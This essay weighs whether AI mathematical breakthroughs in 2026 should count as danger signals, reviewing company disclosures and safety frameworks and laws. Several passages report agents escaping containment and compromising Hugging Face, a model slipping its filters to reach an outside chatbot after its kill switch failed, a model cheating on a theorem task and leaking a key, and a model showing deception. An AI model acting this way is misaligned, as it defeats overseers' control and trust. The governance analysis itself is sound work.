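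*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The high-benefit texts lowered the average risk rating by 0.62 points, and the high-risk texts lowered the average benefit rating by 1.01 points. The low-benefit texts did not make the technologies seem riskier. The researchers caution that neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause, because people might reach the same answers by reasoning.

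The effect was modest, at 0.62 points on a 10-point scale, and none of the technologies was AI. But the error is worse for AI than for nuclear power, because an impressive proof may be evidence that a model can do harm, whereas oil imports have nothing to do with reactor safety. A reader who learns of such a proof should raise their estimate of the risk or leave it unchanged, but the affect heuristic lowers it.

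The same shortcut can lead people who dislike the news to exaggerate the risk. A mathematician who fears for the profession may judge a model more dangerous than the evidence warrants, just as an investor may judge it safer.

### What four announcements disclosed

To judge whether a result is a warning, a reader needs to know how much effort and human help it took, whether the company has tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and who can use the model. OpenAI announced the unit distance, Navier–Stokes and October results itself. According to Golden (2026), in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof himself in a four-page note on his website.

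| | Unit distance, May 20 | Navier–Stokes, September 8 | October release, October 6 | Riemann hypothesis, November 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | "A collection of Erdős problems", with no number | All open Millennium Problems and a few others | About 4,000 problems | No count in press accounts |
| Cost | No price | No price; about 300 billion tokens for all problems | No price; about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | None in press accounts |
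| Human help | "Autonomously"; prompt not described | Described in detail | Most results from one prompt; ten prompts public | Alpöge guided the search |
| Safety assessment of the model | None | None; one sentence on safeguards | None | None in press accounts |
| Model released at the time | No | No | No, but OpenAI was working on it | Unclear |

Publicity usually omits the safety assessment. None of OpenAI's three announcements gives the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI comes closest in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), where it says it kept its usual strict safeguards in place, "including monitoring and isolation". This describes how OpenAI contained the agents, but not what harm they were capable of.

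Readers also had reason to want more detail about the containment of the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* notes that OpenAI agents had recently escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which led OpenAI to pause parts of its development.

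OpenAI may have tested the model privately, but it had very little time, since it began training the model on August 28 and the agents had their proof by September 5. In between, OpenAI also replaced the model with a version that had received further training, so even a thorough test of the version that started the work would not have covered the one that finished it. An honest safety statement might therefore have been that nobody had assessed the model yet, which would have been useful information.

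None of the announcements gives a price either. TechSpot wrote that the Navier–Stokes effort had probably required millions of dollars in computing, and quoted Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, calling it "a very expensive process". The Navier–Stokes announcement does give the number of tokens for every problem the agents attempted. About 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to Navier–Stokes, and the rest went to other problems. After verifying the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computing, and published the results. This helps to show whether the success was a fluke.

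The Navier–Stokes announcement also describes far more human help than the word "autonomous" in news reports suggests. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When about 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. An attacker with the same model would have to make similar decisions about where to concentrate effort.

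Anthropic disclosed more about a lesser result than about the Riemann proof. In August, its model had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that this took about 60 agents, 31 million tokens and a day and a half. After a first run failed, employees told the model to "believe in yourself". Anthropic acknowledged that the model had not managed its original task of settling the hypothesis itself.

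Readers had to rely on Alpöge's personal account of the proof that did settle the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge wrote that near the end "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled". That conveys his delight but doesn't show how much Claude could have done with a less expert partner.

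### Announcing a breakthrough and calling for restraint

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, September 3, 2026. That Sunday, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of the AI race that called for restraint. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof.

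The essay's timing is consistent with either sincere alarm or publicity. OpenAI finished checking the proof in Lean on the day Pachocki published, so he may have known about the proof and been alarmed by it, but someone preparing the public for a dramatic announcement might also have published that day. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that people should know how fast AI is advancing and "what to expect from upcoming models", which is both a warning and a preview of future products.

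Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a critic of the AI industry, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

Axios reports that OpenAI responded by saying it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, said, "My preferred policy is to have one. Right now we don't have one". This doesn't answer Bores, because a voluntary policy on incidents is no substitute for a compulsory audit. A company can consistently want limits on AI and oppose a badly written audit law, but OpenAI would have to explain what was wrong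 with these proposals. Audits could also supply the safety assessments that OpenAI's announcements leave out.

A company may also delay announcing a breakthrough for financial reasons. According to Golden, Alpöge found the Riemann proof late on a Sunday night and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it, because the company was about to sell shares to the public. Alpöge announced it that Friday, the day after the share offering. The delay may have been proper, since a sensational result just before the sale could look like an attempt to raise the price, and five days makes little difference to mathematics. But if a breakthrough is a warning sign, outsiders need to hear about it promptly, and a company's financial schedule is a poor reason to make them wait.

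### When alarm is also marketing

A warning that a model may soon be able to outwit its makers is also a claim that the model is very powerful. It could attract investors and customers, or encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This gives readers a reason to discount warnings from AI companies, especially when the company gives up nothing by issuing them.

Some of the September warnings did have a downside for the people making them or their employer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought his company and OpenAI were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. It is hard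 to see either statement as an advertisement for Anthropic. They are good evidence that some insiders are sincerely afraid, but those insiders could still be wrong about the danger.

People with nothing to sell can also exaggerate the risk. After the Riemann announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

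Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, traces the hypothesis's symbolic importance to a thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into a computer. The story shows how a harmless request to a vastly powerful system could end in disaster, but it doesn't imply that any system able to help with the proof must be that powerful. The uranium comparison has a similar weakness, because physicists know how enriched uranium relates to a bomb, but nobody has measured how an AI's ability to prove theorems relates to its ability to cause a catastrophe.

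Yudkowsky's case is stronger on the pace of AI progress. According to Williams, expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams leaves open whether the proof is a sign of approaching superintelligence or of an ability mostly limited to abstract work such as mathematics and coding.

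Companies can also exaggerate the risk without mentioning it, by overstating what a model has achieved. eWeek reported that, before the unit distance result, OpenAI had been criticized for overstating GPT-5's part in solving other Erdős problems. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on a press call before outsiders could see the proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published version made a narrower claim than the announcement. Anyone who uses breakthroughs as warnings should expect some false alarms from such announcements and wait for the details, at least when a few days' delay would do no harm.

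### The Leiden Declaration

Some mathematicians objected to this kind of publicity before most of the year's famous results. In autumn 2025, about 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University in the Netherlands to discuss how technology would affect mathematics. The meeting led to the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, released in June 2026.

The declaration's signatories include Tao and Aaronson, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. One of the five risks it lists is distorted incentives, which lead companies to announce results in press releases and blog posts instead of peer-reviewed journals. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes a related concern that companies may choose problems that show off a model, even if the answers matter little to mathematics. Jim Portegies,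 who led the project, also complains that companies keep important details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its model AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

The August results show how a fast announcement can mislead. On the day of the release, noze thought that OpenAI, by citing earlier work, had answered the declaration's complaint about missing credit. Scientific American reported that within days, specialists had found that two of the results lacked proper citations.

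The declaration recommends that researchers disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work properly and submit all papers to peer review. It also calls for public funding and for regulation of the AI industry. Its purpose is to protect mathematics, but two of its complaints also matter for judging danger. A company that picks showcase problems may make a model seem more generally capable than it is, and one that hides its methods prevents outsiders from checking, but disclosure would help with both problems.

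### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy would be for companies to publish a risk statement with every major result. In it, they could list the dangerous-capability evaluations they had run on that version of the model, with the results, or admit that they had not run any. The psychology experiments suggest that readers would take notice, since the texts about risk changed people's judgments at least as much as the texts about benefits did.

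They also suggest that the remedy could backfire. In the replication, texts describing a technology's risks as *low* raised its perceived benefits by 0.74 points, so a company would gain from writing a reassuring statement. It is also unclear how people react to a text that covers both risks and benefits. Efendic and colleagues gave 192 participants information about both, and this group would have been the most relevant to a risk statement, but they excluded it because it couldn't be used to test how information about one affects judgments of the other.

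Another remedy is to have different people announce a result and assess the model. The announcers want the result to look important, and they may find it awkward to add that the model may be dangerous or that nobody has checked. The best evidence for this separation is indirect. Outside specialists caught the missing citations in the August results, and OpenAI then corrected its announcement. The specialists could catch them because the papers were public, but an independent risk assessor would also need access to the model. A separate team inside the company would still depend on the company for pay and information.

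OpenAI has tried something similar for mathematics. In September, it approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members accept no payment from AI companies. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements. But AGMAI has no power over companies' decisions, and its purpose is to advise on mathematics, not on catastrophic risk.

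The first task of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) was to advise on more than 100 results that OpenAI had announced without details. OpenAI admitted in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace of the model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community. Its recommendations appeared on September 29, a week before the October release.

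OpenAI wrote that it had used this advice. The October release included an estimate of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, which the August release had left out. This is the best evidence that outside pressure can improve disclosure. But it is only one before-and-after comparison, and OpenAI had already begun to report its total effort in the Navier–Stokes announcement, before the group existed.

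The group's most basic request was for companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI did not follow it, and argued in October that it was important to continue. If companies stopped, the models would be just as capable, but people who treat breakthroughs as warnings would have fewer signs of it.

Standard disclosure of effort and failures is the remedy with the most evidence behind it. News reports do pass the figures on. For example, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gave the number of problems attempted, roughly 4,000, directly under its headline, so readers could work out the model's success rate.

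The figures can only be compared if they use the same definitions, though. Leech and colleagues contrast October's rate of 9% with 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop may only mean that the later problems were harder, and readers can't tell without a list of the problems behind each rate.

Voluntary disclosure has also been inconsistent. In February, when OpenAI submitted proofs to First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, it volunteered that people had chosen some of them as the best of a few attempts, and admitted that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. Its unit distance announcement three months later contains no comparable account of how people selected the proof. Even the October release, which OpenAI prepared with outside advice on disclosure, did not assess what else the model could do.

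## What safety frameworks and laws do with such results

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like the main European and American rules on advanced AI, tie required action to new models, releases, dates, amounts of computing and incidents. None of them lists a mathematical or scientific result as enough by itself to require action, but assessors can use such a result as evidence once one of these triggers has started an assessment.

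### The companies' frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for four dangers. The first two are AI that helps with known chemical or biological weapons and AI that helps with novel ones. The third is AI that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Of these fields, Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research. Hacking has no threshold of its own, even though Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

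Anthropic issues a new Risk Report, its main assessment, every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The 30-day rule applies only to sabotage and automated research, so a new biological ability in an unreleased model wouldn't trigger it. This is perhaps because customers can't misuse a model they have no access to, though a thief or an employee still could.

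Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", which comes close to describing an effort like OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. With 10,000 agents, that effort was certainly large, but OpenAI's staff directed the agents, so a company could argue that it wasn't fully autonomous. The requirement probably didn't apply to the Riemann proof, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. It also depends only on how the company uses the model, so it would apply equally whether the model proved a theorem or tried and failed.

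Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decisions. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

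The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI may not release a model that has reached High until the model has adequate safeguards. If a model reaches Critical for any of the three dangers, the framework also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so this applies even to models OpenAI doesn't plan to release.

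OpenAI usually assesses a model under the framework because it plans to release it. The framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance, and updated models whose abilities grow unexpectedly. A surprising theorem could be the first sign of such an advance or unexpected growth, but someone at OpenAI would have to recognize it as one. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

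OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system of reviews that the company added on November 18, 2026. A model now passes through three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access, monitors everything its most capable ones do, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model that proved a famous conjecture during research would already be under these controls, but the proof wouldn't trigger a new review. The next review would happen only when OpenAI wanted to let its employees use the model.

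In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed an earlier checkpoint. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, so that assessment would start before the model could produce a breakthrough. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

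The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also addresses, more tentatively, models that might undermine human control. The company tests its strongest models regularly and reassesses a model that shows meaningful new abilities. The tests have alert thresholds that serve as early warnings. When a model reaches one, the company must prepare a response plan, which internal safety councils review. Most of the framework's protections are required at release, but those for AI research acceleration also apply to large-scale internal use.

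A proof might count as a meaningful new ability under Google's framework. It fits that description more naturally than anything in Anthropic's policy, because Google wouldn't first have to decide which danger had increased.

### The laws

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Companies can voluntarily use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The Code names four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

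A company that has signed the Code must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the European market, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office. During development, it makes lighter checks at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of computing or at the end of a training stage. It could choose a breakthrough as one of these points, but the Code doesn't require it to. It must also update its report if a change in the model's abilities seriously weakens the case for accepting the risk.

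It is unclear how far these duties apply to models that a company uses only internally, since the Act largely exempts research and development before a model is on the market. The Act also provides for an outside scientific panel that can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. The panel could cite a striking theorem as one reason for an alert if it had enough other information about the model.

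California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or other serious crimes by a model, or a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a safety framework and issue a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

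The internal-use summaries make SB 53 better suited to unreleased models than its reputation as a transparency law might suggest. But each company decides what to assess, and a successful proof is not a reportable incident, because the law defines those as involving harm, loss of control or deception of the developer.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates a state office to oversee developers. It doesn't add beneficial breakthroughs to what they must report.

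OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet the Californian and European requirements. It states that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal computing thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's own policy can therefore cover a dangerous model that the law does not.

### Why computing is a poor measure of danger

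Lawmakers had good reasons to base thresholds on the amount of computing used in training. A company can estimate that amount before training starts, and regulators can apply the threshold without first agreeing on what a model can do. A high threshold also spares university laboratories and small companies paperwork meant for a few rich developers.

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, and notes that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing the models took. California's threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore miss most of the models Anthropic released that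 year.

The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained or started to train even one model above the threshold, because it then counts as a frontier developer and must publish a framework. The law is weaker in the duties it attaches to individual models. Anthropic could legally release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing a safety report, although its own policy would still apply.

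The gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic's policy uses an example in which efficiency triples every year. At that rate, the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years, so a model that would have needed 10^26 operations at the start of 2025 would need only 10^25, the European threshold, by early 2027. If overall progress in the same example doubled while computing power kept growing at its old rate, efficiency would improve 27-fold a year, and the tenfold drop would take about eight months. An algorithmic breakthrough in AI research would therefore make models more capable while also letting more of them fall below the law's threshold.

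Training thresholds also exclude the computing used to run a finished model. Even if a law counted it, the effort that settled the Navier–Stokes Millennium Problem would add little toward the threshold. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens. If each token took two trillion operations, a plausible guess for a very large model, the total would be 2.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 0.3% of the Californian threshold.

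Anthropic had trouble with computing in its own policy long before the disclosure. In October 2024, it admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to leave the required safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold scale-up, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. California lawmakers at least expected the number to become outdated, since SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

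### Three results under six sets of rules

The table shows what each framework or law would require if an unreleased model produced a celebrated result, nobody had been hurt, and the model hadn't escaped its controls. "Arguable" means the answer depends on interpretation.

| | A theorem | A large algorithmic speedup | A new biological result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Arguable: an analysis within 30 days, if Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research | The same; a faster way to train AI could also count toward the research threshold | No analysis of weapons risk before release |
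| OpenAI's framework | Arguable: an assessment, if the model is an internal agent and a substantial advance | The same, with safeguards during development if the model has reached Critical for cyberattacks or self-improvement | The same, with safeguards during development if the model has reached Critical for biology |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Arguable: a new assessment, if the proof shows meaningful new abilities | The same; large-scale internal use may need a safety review if the model can speed up AI research | The same, with a response plan if the model reaches an alert threshold |
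| EU Code of Practice | Arguable: probably nothing before the model is on the market, unless the company chose such a result as a checkpoint | The same | The same |
| California's SB 53 | No new duty; arguable whether the model belongs in the next summary of internal risks | The same, with a stronger case if the speedup helps with cyberattacks | The same, with a stronger case if the result bears on weapons |
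| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing before 2027, then much as in California | The same | The same |

All six texts can be read as allowing a company to do nothing about a theorem. The company usually decides whether the condition holds. For example, Anthropic's 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly greater, and a company that doesn't investigate may never determine this.

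The biological column is surprising, because beneficial results are more direct evidence of danger in biology than in any other field. Anthropic's rules for unreleased models leave out weapons, while OpenAI's include them. This difference would matter little if Anthropic released a model within weeks, but on November 30 the company paused the general release of its most advanced models. A model's biological abilities can go without a required public analysis for as long as the model stays unreleased.

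Companies can do more than safety frameworks and laws require. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, yet Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the weaknesses they had found in current encryption before telling anyone else. Both companies chose to do this, and another company could have chosen differently.

### Achievements as evidence

The companies already use achievements as evidence in their assessments. Anthropic's policy calls for Risk Reports to include test results and, where appropriate, "other evidence we considered in assessing the level of risk". This wording is broad enough to cover a proof, a drug candidate or routine programming work.

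Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026, which covers February to July, drew on the programming results. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. When tests can no longer distinguish between models, assessors have to look at how the models perform in actual work.

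Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. This would ordinarily count as a benefit, but Anthropic was using it to judge a danger. Its system cards do the same for individual models. For example, Anthropic counted Mythos 5.1's success at designing RNA as an early indicator for novel weapons.

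The report also described an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of the Risk Reports, changed his mind because this one disclosed a lot that Anthropic could have withheld, some of it alarming. For example, the commentary on the report mentions an unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's filters. The gap led Anthropic to revise its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

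Results can be slow to enter the assessment this way. A Risk Report may describe the situation as of 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later, so a result that arrived just after the first cutoff could be missing from scheduled reports for about seven months. The unit distance disproof and the Riemann proof were six months apart, which is shorter than that delay.

It also gives assessors a lot of discretion. In February, Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders can check such judgments only if they see the evidence, and most readers have far less access to it than METR did. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed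 from the public version of its February report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

### What set off OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed or stopped parts of its work several times in 2026, so we can compare its written rules with what led it to act. In June, it tightened its controls as its models approached the top threshold for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. In July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it immediately stopped running its most capable models in any research job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet.

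On August 7, OpenAI disclosed that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the disclosure followed internal evaluations. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

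The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as its two main reasons. It adds that these developments, "combined with rapid progress in our internal research", made better safeguards more urgent. This phrase is the closest OpenAI came to naming an achievement as a cause. It may refer to mathematics, since the company published ten results from an internal version of Astra that month, but it could equally refer to faster training methods or any other research under way there.

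An incident and a test set off the August pause, and achievements were at most a contributing reason. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". She also notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. The framework seems to have worked roughly as an if-then commitment should, and OpenAI acted on the mere possibility that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase in computing, since the new monitoring adds about 20% to what the monitored models use when they run.

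Two events in September allow a cleaner comparison. On September 8, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, one of the most impressive achievements by any AI system, and didn't announce a pause. On September 20, an internal research model that was trying to answer a research question found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models until October 1.

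TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to abandon that model's training and start again. A theorem can't show that a safeguard has failed, but this escape did, even though it caused little harm.

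But beneficial work can also produce incidents. That week OpenAI disclosed, among other things, that a model trying to cheat at a theorem-proving task had publicly posted a researcher's access key. A company that checked only whether the theorem was proved would have missed the more important event.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in testing, rather than because of an outside incident or anything it had discovered. The company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, which it had planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people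 had asked it to do.

Incidents have also led to legal action. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 cases in which its agents escaped from testing environments. No one sued over a proof, and there are no obvious grounds for doing so.

### Are specific tests enough?

The best argument for the present design is that different dangers need different tests and precautions. EconoTimes reported that in November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology, but only Astra as High for self-improvement. No theorem that the models proved could have shown this difference between them. The precautions differ too, because a filter for questions about biological viruses does not stop a model from attacking a computer network.

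The events of August support the same argument. Astra's mathematical results alone would have given OpenAI only a vague reason to worry about hacking. OpenAI's evaluations measured hacking directly and gave it a much better reason. That both gave cause for concern is mildly encouraging for anyone who uses theorems as warnings, but OpenAI didn't need the theorems to recognize the risk.

This defense depends on the quality of the tests, and Anthropic now relies somewhat less on specific tests. It acknowledges in its policy that it can't specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy calls for a strong overall argument that the model is safe, and Anthropic's best tests of research ability had stopped being informative by August. When assessors already weigh many kinds of evidence, it is harder to justify having no rule about the kind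 that attracts the most attention.

Outside reviewers have mostly criticized how much the companies leave to their own judgment. METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

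Anthropic's reason is again that a less careful rival might take the lead. Even someone who accepts this should want an outsider to check the flexible parts. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right, so an assessor could ignore an extraordinary proof and still pass.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

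Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants some of this to become law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation: required risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace at which the most capable models advance. He still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead, but he is now convinced that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

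Three of the principles could affect the cases in the table. The speed limits would apply most directly to an algorithmic speedup in AI research. A rule about pace might apply whenever results arrived much faster than expected, depending on how lawmakers measured pace. Evaluators inside a company would matter for all three kinds of result, because someone with an employee's access could hear about a proof the day the model produced it, see how many attempts it took, and ask for a test of the model's hacking or biology abilities before the public knew the model existed.

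Amodei says Anthropic has long supported requiring risk assessments for "commercially released models". A law that followed this earlier position would make the assessments less useful, because most of the year's famous results came from models that nobody outside the company could buy. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the industry. Until a law requires such steps, a company can decide how much its evaluators see.

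## Designing a rule that a breakthrough sets off

Anyone who wants a beneficial breakthrough alone to require action has to write a new rule. The obvious model is the if-then commitment, which the researcher Holden Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that these commitments can appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous. People who expect a dangerous capability soon can expect precautions just as soon, and anyone who doubts it will ever arrive can expect little expense beyond some tests. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies follow this model.

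### What makes a good trigger

Karnofsky calls a capability that sets off precautions a tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives five criteria for choosing one:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to harm society.
- The precautions may be hard to put in place, so companies need to prepare.
- Without them, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
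- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

In one of his limit evals, a model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could then show that, so he thinks the company should treat the danger as real.

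Karnofsky proposes six tripwires, and none is a beneficial achievement. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, one is much cheaper political persuasion, and one is the automation of AI research. A few of these abilities would also do a lot of good. For example, software developers might be the main users of a model that finds software flaws quickly, and Karnofsky thinks automated AI research could bring extreme benefits as well as extreme risks. He also expects AI to become good at AI research before research in other fields, so he would use the first as an early indicator of the second. People who treat an AI's proof of a theorem as a warning also infer one ability from another, but they start from an ability that is harmless in itself.

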